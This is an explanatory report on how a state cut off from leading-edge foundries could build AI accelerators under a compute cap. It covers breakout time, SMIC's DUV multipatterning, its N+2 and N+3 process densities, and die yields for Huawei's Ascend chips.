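# Surging AI chip production without leading-edge foundries: older process nodes and domestic accelerators

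## What is a compute breakout, and what would it take to make the chips at home?

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of such chips and the machines for making them. Some researchers want governments to go further and agree on a compute cap, a limit on the computing used to train AI models or on the AI chips a party may hold.

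Suppose a state has lost access to TSMC and every foundry like it, while a compute cap is in force or being negotiated. The state decides to make accelerators itself, using older manufacturing processes, its own designs and any foreign parts it has stockpiled. How much computing power could it get, and how soon? China is the main case because it has the only such industry operating at scale.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Drafters can state it as a total (FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) or as a speed (FLOP per second), and the total is the speed multiplied by the running time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,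 propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, running at half their peak speed, would need about two years to reach that total. By the same arithmetic, 1,600 of them would need about a week, so a limit on training depends in practice on knowing who holds the chips.

A *breakout* means leaving or violating such a limit by building up compute, openly or in secret. *Breakout time* runs from the decision to break out until the state has enough compute for the prohibited training or use. Scher and colleagues define it more broadly, ending only when somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The narrower definition leaves out the research and the training run, so the dangerous model would arrive some time after the chips, but it isolates the part that depends on chip production.

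Frontier-relevant compute can mean enough accelerators to train or run a model near the best of its day, or enough to exceed the threshold set by a cap. These two amounts can be far apart. Scher and colleagues set their 10²⁴ threshold slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. A state could exceed a threshold that low with a stock of chips that would leave it well behind the leading laboratories.

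### The Iran deal, and where the comparison fails

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. It let Iran keep enriching uranium, within limits on centrifuges and stockpiles. That year would give other governments time to notice a rush to build a bomb and stop it.

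An AI agreement could work the same way. The parties would set the limits on models and chips together, so that a cheater would need longer to reach dangerous capabilities than the others would need to catch it. If they permitted stronger models, a cheater would start closer to dangerous capabilities, so the parties would have to permit fewer chips to keep the same margin.

The comparison with nuclear centrifuges works well on the supply side, and AI supplies may even be easier to restrict. Centrifuge parts have Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers, while only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines required for the densest chips.

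The comparison with Iran fits less well when it comes to existing stock. Iran had no bombs, whereas accelerators are already in data centres around the world, including some in places where their makers were not allowed to sell them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total compute. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million because much smuggling goes undetected. Anywhere in that range, China would already have compute at the start of a breakout, so the useful question about domestic production is how much it would add.

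Another difficulty with the uranium comparison is that accelerators run AI models, which now do part of the research that produces better ones, while enriched uranium does nothing to speed up further enrichment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to match the leader's frozen models. After a year of honest compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would therefore catch a follower that cheats at the start before it catches up, but not one that begins cheating a year later.

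These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the lag and the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the growth rate. The effect of the follower's compute on the result matters more for chip production. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Gan's follower has no trouble adding chips, but one that had to make its own in older plants would probably add them more slowly, so the margin would also shrink more slowly.

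A one-year margin may be too short. If a forecast of AI progress can be wrong by a factor of three, an expected year might turn out to be four months, which is a reason to aim for two or three years. The margin would be much longer if governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain behind them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They don't recommend this, because it would also end the harmless uses of AI.

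### Open withdrawal, secret production and ordinary catching up

In an open withdrawal, the state announces that it is leaving the agreement or stops pretending to comply. It can then run every plant around the clock and build data centres in plain view. The main obstacle is how other countries respond in the meantime, which could range from sanctions to sabotage or force. Inspection cannot prevent this kind of breakout, but it may help countries agree sooner on whether one is happening. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds a chip supply chain while a member in good standing, and then withdraws.

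Secret production has to stay small enough to escape notice at every step. Building a chip industry from nothing is slow and conspicuous, so a hidden programme would more likely divert dies or memory from known factories, or begin with chips that never reached an inspector's register. *Introducing Plan A*, which describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-Chinese agreement, gives the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and the remaining 1.5% of a very large stock can still be a lot of chips.

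At the end of 2026, China is trying to catch up rather than break out. It is building accelerators under American export controls, and no compute cap exists for it to violate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents those controls as half of a strategy for widening the absolute gap in compute, with American industrial policy and foreign partnerships as the other half. People reasonably judge that strategy by comparing Chinese output with Nvidia's. Under a cap, the comparison would be with the permitted amount, and a state that makes a tiny fraction of what Nvidia makes, and has lost the commercial race, may still hold many times what the cap allows.

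Nearly all the evidence on Chinese accelerators comes from an industry catching up under ordinary conditions, selling to paying customers and still getting some of its tools from foreign suppliers. The evidence is a decent guide to what the industry can do now, but a weaker one to what it would do under emergency orders or a complete embargo.

### From wafer to server

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. In a step called lithography, the plant coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then etch away or deposit material according to the pattern, and the cycle repeats for each layer. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical *logic dies*, the pieces of silicon that will do the arithmetic. Each die can be at most about 850 square millimetres. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is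 called the yield.

The logic die needs a constant supply of data, and ordinary memory on a circuit board delivers it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking dies of DRAM, the usual working memory of computers, and connecting them vertically. Memory makers grind the DRAM wafers down to tens of microns before stacking the dies. Logic foundries do not normally make HBM, so a country that wants to build accelerators without foreign suppliers needs two quite different industries.

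Packaging places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an *interposer*, usually a slice of silicon that carries dense copper wiring but does no computing. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Makers test the dies before packaging and the finished package afterward, because a failure after assembly wastes good silicon and memory. As Epoch AI notes in a study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, people use "chip" for both a single die and a whole package. Because many packages contain two dies, this ambiguity can throw a production count off by a factor of two.

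The accelerators then go into servers, and the servers into a cluster. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. When the network can't keep up, their arithmetic units sit idle. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker accelerators by connecting more of them in one fast network. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72.

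### The scarcest input sets the output

Each accelerator needs working logic dies, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three, counting any stockpiles, limits how many a country can finish. A hypothetical country that makes enough logic dies for 100 accelerators a month and enough memory for 40, and can package 80, finishes 40 a month. Another logic plant would not raise its output. If it also has a stockpile of foreign HBM, enough for 50 more accelerators, it can finish 80 in the first month, when packaging is the limit. It finishes 50 in the second month, using the last of the stockpile, and 40 a month after that.

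A stockpile can therefore help a great deal in a short surge but very little in a decade-long competition. The limit also shifts when designers change the chip. By Epoch AI's reading, Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of the HBM in most accelerators, which reduces its bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in speed that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The *H100-equivalent* expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, a model that began shipping in 2022. At its peak, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Another accelerator's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by the H100's in the same number format. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reaches about 1,000 trillion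 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a thousand of them count as about 500 H100-equivalents. American export rules use a similar measure, total processing performance, which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits and gives the H100 a score of 15,824.

These figures all describe peak performance on paper. The same 950DT has roughly the memory bandwidth of an H100, so it may be worth well over half an H100 in work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating text token by token. Software can matter even more. Epoch AI cites measurements by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per accelerator with one software framework and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall short of their on-paper performance in practice.

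Scher and colleagues still use this unit because they think operations per second matter more than a chip's other properties, though their draft also uses memory to determine which clusters need monitoring. The unit seems right for a cap, because an owner should not be able to declare a smaller stock by claiming that its software is bad, especially when the software could improve the following year. But the figure probably overstates what a state could train on domestic accelerators.

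### Which chips are "mature"?

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The industry names nodes in nanometres, but the names no longer match any physical dimension of the chip. In public debate, "mature" often refers to every process behind TSMC's best, which groups together factories with very different uses.

| Class | Lithography | Use for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Leading edge | EUV (13.5 nm light) | Nvidia's current products |
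| 7 nm-class | Deep ultraviolet, or DUV (193 nm light), with heavy multipatterning | Huawei's Ascend line |
| 14 nm to 16 nm | DUV, with less multipatterning | Possible, at much lower density |
| Mature: 28 nm and coarser | DUV, mostly single exposures | Poor; suits cars, appliances and industrial equipment |

SMIC, China's leading foundry, reaches the 7 nm class without EUV machines by multipatterning, which builds one fine pattern from several coarser steps. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin generation, fits about 224 million. China is also developing its own EUV machines. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) cites a Reuters investigation, which found that a group of former ASML engineers had built a prototype, but Epoch AI does not expect the effort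 to succeed until after 2030.

Domestic accelerators that trail the leading edge by a few years can still be useful for frontier work if there are enough of them. TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, on its 4 nm process. According to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hoppers in December 2025, and earlier generations stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years.

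The chip industry calls a 28 nm plant mature, but the draft by Scher and colleagues defines "advanced computer chips" as anything made at 28 nm or finer. A treaty's count of advanced factories could therefore include many that have never produced a competitive accelerator die, and a press report on China's strength in mature chips may not cover the few production lines that can make one.

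## How are 7 nm-class chips made without EUV lithography?

The finest wires in SMIC's newest chips repeat every 32.5 nanometres. No lens can focus 193 nm DUV light into lines that close together, so SMIC relies on multipatterning. Other chipmakers did the same before they had EUV machines, so the method works. For a state without EUV, the open questions are how many transistors it can get from each wafer this way and how much further it can take the method.

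### What a single exposure can print

Engineers describe a set of parallel lines by its *pitch*, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. A short formula gives the finest lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects the image, such as the angle of the illumination, the light-sensitive film and the mask (the plate that carries the pattern). Engineers can lower k₁ by improving these, but for a single exposure it can't go below 0.25. This limit exists because lines on the mask split the light into separate beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The lens must capture at least two beams to form an image of the lines, and at a k₁ of 0.25 two beams barely fit,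 at opposite edges of the lens.

The best DUV machines hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The smallest possible half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 35.7 nm, for a pitch of about 71 nm. A factory needs some margin, and at a k₁ of 0.28 the pitch is 80 nm. Most EUV machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nm, so their smallest possible half-pitch is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or 10.2 nm, for a pitch of about 20 nm.

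To print lines 32.5 nm apart, an EUV machine needs a k₁ of 0.40, which is easy to achieve. A DUV machine would need 0.11, less than half the minimum.

*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes with its N+3 process. The chip has 14 metal wiring layers, numbered M0 at the bottom to M13 at the top. M4 to M6 have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, about the limit for one DUV exposure. The parts that need multipatterning are the four layers below them and the transistors, which all have finer features.

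### Printing the lines in several rounds

The simplest solution is to print only some of the lines at a time. To make lines at a 40 nm pitch, the factory prints every other line, at an 80 nm pitch, and etches them into a hard layer that will survive the next steps. It then coats the wafer with fresh light-sensitive film, prints the remaining lines and etches again. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. A 32.5 nm pitch takes three rounds, each at a 97.5 nm pitch, because two rounds would each need a 65 nm pitch, which is below the limit for a single exposure.

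This method depends heavily on *overlay*, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of an earlier one. If all the lines and gaps should be 20 nm wide but the second set of lines lands 4 nm too far to the right, the gaps will alternate between 24 nm and 16 nm. Wires that are too close interfere with each other or short-circuit. A third round of patterning adds another chance of misplacement.

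In one variant, the factory coats the sides of the first lines with a thin film before printing the second set. The film's thickness then sets the gap between neighbouring lines, even if the second set lands slightly off target, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki.

### Multiplying lines with a thin film

*Self-aligned double patterning* gets two lines from each printed one, with a single exposure for the whole set:

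1. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at twice the pitch it wants.
2. It deposits an even film over the mandrels and the gaps between them.
3. It etches straight down, just long enough to clear the film from the flat surfaces. The film on the sides of the mandrels is much thicker in that direction, so it survives as thin upright walls, called spacers.
4. It removes the mandrels, leaving two spacers for each one, at half the printed pitch.
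5. It etches the spacer pattern into the layer below.

*Self-aligned quadruple patterning* repeats the middle steps, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second set. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, this way. Mandrels 128 nm apart would give the 32 nm fin spacing they measured. The M0 wires, at 32.5 nm, also appear to be made by quadruple patterning, while M1 and M2, at 38 and 40 nm, fit double patterning. Double patterning M1 would require printing mandrels 76 nm apart, which takes a k₁ of 0.27 and leaves very little room for finer spacing.

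Because all the spacers come from one exposure, overlay error cannot shift them relative to each other, but their spacing can still be uneven. A mandrel that is 2 nm too wide pushes its two spacers 2 nm further apart and narrows the gaps outside them. In the Kirin 9030, the ordinary M0 wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which Ahmad and Wagner think is consistent with quadruple patterning.

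Spacers also produce only long parallel lines, joined in loops around the ends of the mandrels, whereas a circuit needs separate wires that end in particular places. The factory uses one or more *cut masks* to remove unwanted stretches of line or block them before the final etch. Overlay matters again here, because each cut has to hit one line and miss its neighbours. The gaps between the M0 wires are about 10 nm wide. A cut as wide as the 32.5 nm pitch, centred on one wire, would extend about 5 nm past it on each side and stop about 5 nm short of the next wires. The combined error in the cut's size and position has to stay within that 5 nm. Using materials that etch at very different rates can relax this requirement, because a cut that overlaps a neighbouring line then leaves it intact.

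The patterning method affects how credible pessimistic forecasts of SMIC's output are. In a SemiWiki thread that Nenni opened, *Huawei, the leader in Chinese semiconductor development*, one contributor associates the low yield predictions with repeated litho-etch rounds, and calls quadruple patterning much simpler but better suited to long lines with few different spacings. The teardown suggests that SMIC uses spacers for its tightest layers, which would make the worst forecasts less convincing. The cuts and the vertical connections between layers still require extra masks.

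### Extra steps and the precedent from TSMC

Each additional exposure uses time on the most expensive machines in the factory. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) puts SMIC's 7 nm process at more than 60 lithography layers and conservatively assumes that a machine can expose 165 wafers an hour, half the rate ASML advertised. At that speed, 60 exposures take about 22 minutes of machine time per wafer. Ten more would cut the machines' output by a seventh. Each exposure also requires coating, baking, development, etching, cleaning and measurement, and the wafer often waits for a free machine between steps.

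The extra steps also cause defects. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC now seems to expose some layers up to four times, with the risk of defects rising each time. If each extra step ruined 0.5% of the dies, 20 extra steps would ruin nearly 10%.

TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm products without EUV, according to James in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, an article for TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells the measurements. James expects longer production times and probably lower yields than with EUV. But Patel and colleagues say that TSMC expanded its first 7 nm process, N7, to more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield. TSMC used ASML's NXT:1980i, a DUV machine from the series that SMIC could still import in 2023.

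TSMC's precedent covers SMIC's older processes better than its newest, N+3, which goes beyond what TSMC did with the same tools. TSMC's N6, a later version of N7 that gained density without directly shrinking the pitches, has a minimum metal pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can produce. N+3 has a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nm and needs quadruple patterning for its lowest wires.

### SMIC's three generations

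SMIC's first 7 nm process, N+1, became publicly known in 2022. According to an analysis on SemiWiki, its gates and second metal layer had the same pitches as TSMC's older 10 nm process, and its fins were further apart. SMIC made up for this with a more compact layout and reached 89 million transistors per square millimetre. eeNews Europe, reporting on TechInsights' examination of the chip, confirmed that SMIC had used only DUV machines.

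N+2 appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights measured the chip's die at 107 square millimetres, 2% larger than that of the earlier Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process. The Kirin 9000S's features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of 5 nm processes.

N+3 followed in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner compared it with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6. The measurements below come from their teardown, and the N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes they report.

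| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch (nm) | – | 30–32 | 34 |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| M0 pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 pitch (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch (nm) | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch (nm) | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The *cell height* is the height of the standard blocks that designers assemble into logic circuits. SMIC shrank these blocks partly by rearranging their contents. It uses only two fins for each transistor, where early fin-based processes used three or four, and places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate instead of off to one side. It also leaves only a narrow break between neighbouring blocks, as TSMC does in N6. These changes save area without finer printing, but each has a drawback. For example, a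 transistor with fewer fins carries less current.

N+3 thus packs transistors slightly more densely than N6, although TSMC uses some EUV for N6. SMIC achieves this by printing its two lowest wiring layers, M0 and M1, more finely than TSMC does. Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading too much into the most impressive figure, the 32.5 nm M0 pitch. It is finer than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, but M0 only connects transistors within a block, and the density of a whole chip also depends on the layers above.

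### Is N+3 a 7 nm or a 5 nm process?

Reports disagree on whether SMIC's N+3 process is 7 nm-class or 5 nm-class, sometimes even when they cite the same firm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, calls it a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology and "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as approaching the 5 nm class. The same day, Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) cited TechInsights' work in reporting a 5 nm-class process. A later, more detailed TechInsights study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, again placed N+3 in the 7 nm class.

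The measurements support TechInsights' original verdict. N+3 is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6, but it would have to be more than a fifth denser still, at roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre, to match TSMC's 5 nm process. Tom's Hardware places it between 7 nm and 5 nm, which is also fair, though it is much closer to 7 nm. Process labels from product launches deserve particular caution. In 2025, Huawei introduced a laptop whose chip was supposedly SMIC's first at 5 nm, but LaPedus reports in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that TechInsights found it was made on the older 7 nm process.

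Chips with similar density can still differ in performance and power use. In the same teardown report, an Apple core designed for low power delivers 20% more integer performance on 1 watt than the Kirin 9030's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Apple has both a newer TSMC process and better core designs, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

Published figures for N+3's transistor density differ. Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per square millimetre, which matches the teardown's 113.4, while press accounts of TechInsights' work have given about 120. KrASIA's *Huawei proposes “Tau scaling law” to extend chip advances beyond Moore’s law* reports that Huawei claims 155 for the Kirin 9030 Pro.

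Ahmad and Wagner calculated transistor density with a standard formula rather than by counting transistors across the chip. The formula combines the areas of two common circuits, a small logic gate (weighted 60%) and a storage element called a scan flip-flop (weighted 40%). Their published figures all work out to about 1.474 transistors per rectangle one gate pitch wide and one cell height tall. In N+3, that rectangle measures 57 by 228 nm, or 12,996 square nanometres, which gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre.

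Small differences in measurement therefore change the result noticeably. A gate pitch of 55 nm and a cell height of 223 nm would give 120 million transistors per square millimeter. TechInsights sells the exact dimensions it measured to subscribers, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but 113 and 120 million could easily describe the same process.

Huawei must calculate density differently from the teardown. The company says that density rose from 126 to 155 million transistors per square millimetre over three years, or 23%. If the lower figure refers to N+2, as the dates suggest, the teardown shows a rise from 93 to 113 million over the same period, or 22%. Both of Huawei's figures are about 1.36 times the teardown's. Huawei may be including memory cells, which are much denser than logic. By Ahmad and Wagner's estimate of their size, the smallest memory cells in N+3 would hold about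 230 million transistors per square millimetre. Whatever the reason, Huawei's 155 million is not comparable with a foundry's figure from the standard formula.

### No new process in late 2026

Huawei's flagship phone chip of autumn 2026, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has two stacked dies. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the die with most of the computing circuits was made on SMIC's N+3 process and the one with the cache memory on N+2. IT之家 repeats this in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an October report on microscope photographs of the dies. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it, but it agrees with Huawei's claim, reported by Li (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, that it raised density by 55% at the same process node.

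That increase takes Huawei's figure from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. However, the new figure counts the transistors on both stacked dies but the area of only one. Counting the area of both gives about 119 million, which is lower than the original 155 million, so stacking did not increase the number of transistors per square millimetre of wafer, though it may have other benefits.

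### The gap to TSMC, and where DUV runs out

SMIC's N+3 has about half the density of TSMC's N3P, which fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. Before accounting for defects, SMIC therefore needs about two wafers to make as many transistors as TSMC gets from one. A state that only wants to exceed a compute cap could accept this if it had enough wafers.

Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's over the next five years. It expects TSMC to bring a 1.6 nm-class process into production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, while SMIC moves to N+4 and N+5.

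SMIC has published no specifications for N+4 or N+5. The available figures are Ahmad and Wagner's projections of what further changes the N+3 design would allow. For N+4, they reduce the gate pitch to 54 nm and the cell height to 198 nm, which gives 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. The shorter cells would have room for four M0 wires instead of five, and the M2 pitch would have to fall to about 35 nm.

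The resolution formula shows why that last change is expensive. A DUV machine cannot print mandrels less than about 71 nm apart, so double patterning cannot produce lines less than about 36 nm apart. An M2 pitch of 35 nm is below that limit and requires quadruple patterning. M1 would shrink to 36 nm and probably need quadruple patterning too, unless SMIC spaced those wires much more widely and accepted less flexible wiring. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but think the combination would take longer than the step from N+2 to N+3, cost more and leave less room for error.

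Their N+5 would reach 163.6 million by moving the power supply to the back of the chip. This frees space on the front, where some wires could even be slightly coarser. SMIC would have to thin the wafers and line up structures on both sides, which it does not do today. Shrinking the gate pitch offers little further help, because manufacturers have not gone below about 48 nm even with EUV.

By the formula alone, quadruple patterning could reach a pitch of about 18 nm, but practical limits, including the number of cut masks, come earlier. The contributor to Nenni's thread estimates that a 3 nm-class process would need four cut masks for M1, compared with two at 5 nm. James thinks DUV could get SMIC to 5 nm and potentially 3 nm if the government ignored the cost. However, SMIC does not seem determined to make the finest possible lines. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, Chen describes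 an SMIC patent application that combines quadruple patterning with repeated litho-etch rounds, apparently to give designers more freedom at looser pitches.

In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's N+3 process to produce a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. They estimated that the lack of EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. The process arrived on time, but its density was at least 13% below the forecast.

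N+3's suitability for accelerators is less certain than its performance in phones. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that large AI dies would have low yields on it. Epoch AI nevertheless attributes the dies of Huawei's Ascend 950 and its planned successor, the 960, to N+3. It expects the Ascend line to use N+4 only from the 970, in late 2028. A state that began a breakout before then would mostly copy N+3 and N+2 into more factories. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is already licensing both processes to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

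## How many working chips come from each wafer, and at what cost?

SMIC fits fewer transistors on a wafer than TSMC, and many of them end up in dies that don't work. One speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a die. Large dies are the most likely to be ruined this way, and accelerators have some of the largest dies in the industry.

### From defects to working dies

Engineers measure the cleanliness of a process by its *defect density*, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Multiplying this by a die's area gives the average number of defects per die. If defects land at random and independently of each other, the chance that a die has none is

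yield = exp(−defect density × area)

Yield therefore falls exponentially with area. If half of all dies work at one size, only a quarter will work at twice that size.

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a phone chip with a 137-square-millimetre die. Solving 0.7 = exp(−density × 1.37) gives about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. This figure is only illustrative, since neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its actual defect density, but it can be used to estimate the share of larger dies that would work on the same production line.

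| Die | Area (mm²) | Candidate dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

The candidate counts come from a standard approximation that divides the area of a 300 mm wafer by the area of the die and subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Each of these Ascend accelerators contains two logic dies, so one wafer provides enough working dies for about 25 Ascend 950s or 7 Ascend 910Cs. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, one wafer would yield about 19 finished 950s or 5 finished 910Cs.

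The exponential formula is often too pessimistic for large dies because real defects tend to cluster, for example along a scratch. A cluster hits the same few dies several times and leaves others clean, so more dies survive. A common correction is yield = (1 + density × area / α)^−α, where a small α means strong clustering. With α = 2, a line that gets 70% on the phone chip would get 26% on the 910C die and 41% on the 950 die, compared with 18% and 35% under the exponential formula.

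Spare circuits help even more. Suppose identical cores fill 60% of the 910C die, and the chip can run with one core switched off. The other 40% of the die must be free of defects, and the chance of that is 50% at 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The chance that the cores have no more than one defect in total is 72%. The yield is then 36%, twice the original figure.

A maker can also sell partly working dies as slower products. CSIS reports that Nvidia has customers for its slower chips but that demand for Huawei's is low. A government in a hurry could use them anyway, so commercial yields may understate how many usable chips a breakout programme would get from the same wafers.

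Other failures have little to do with random defects. If the overlay drifts or the transistors come out too slow, whole regions of a wafer can fail regardless of die size, and a phone chip's yield is then a poor guide to an accelerator's.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Huawei reduced each of the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

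In the example, the smaller dies give 3.5 times as many accelerators per wafer, but each accelerator is weaker. Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026 imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents and a 950 as 0.5. A wafer of 950s would therefore provide about 12.7 H100-equivalents, 2.3 times the 5.6 from a wafer of 910Cs. The 950 also uses the newer N+3 process, which may have more defects. If the 910C's defect density stayed at the example's 0.26, a wafer of 950s would provide more computing power as long as its own defect density was below about 0.47.

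Yield probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. N+3 is denser than N+2, and that alone would shrink a 665 mm² die to roughly 545 mm². A purported photograph of one version of the 950 also shows what look like separate dies for input and output, so Huawei may have moved some circuits off the main dies.

Dividing the logic between two dies helps only because the factory can test each die before packaging. Two untested 400 mm² dies would both work 12% of the time, as often as one 800 mm² die. With testing, the packaging plant can pair working dies, and the wafer gives 25 working pairs instead of 8 working large dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes combining small dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

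Huawei may lose some of this gain. It plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, but Epoch AI expects N+4 to increase density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies, which have lower yields, or from more dies per package, which use more wafer area.

### Reported yields, 2024 to 2026

A teardown can measure a chip's density but not the manufacturing yield, because manufacturers sell only working chips. Public yield figures for SMIC come mostly from unnamed insiders and analysts.

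Most reports put the yield of Ascend dies on the older N+2 process close to 20%. In early 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. Later that year, Saxena reported for Asia Financial that four out of five Ascend chips were defective. CSIS's source said that roughly 16 of about 80 candidate dies on a wafer were fully functional, which is also about 20%.

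In February 2025, the Financial Times's sources put the 910C's yield at nearly 40%, which made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, according to Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Huawei was aiming for 60%, the industry standard for similar chips. In March, CSIS's sources said the 40% figure was wrong and the yield was still 20%.

CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted partly working dies. This is plausible because tolerating one faulty core was enough to double the yield in the calculation above. Both figures could then describe the same wafers. A 20% yield also fits better with CSIS's range of 50% to 70% for SMIC's phone chips. It implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and at that density the Kirin 9020 would yield 72%, compared with 83% if the Ascend yield were 40%. But CSIS supplied both the 20% figure and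 the phone range, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

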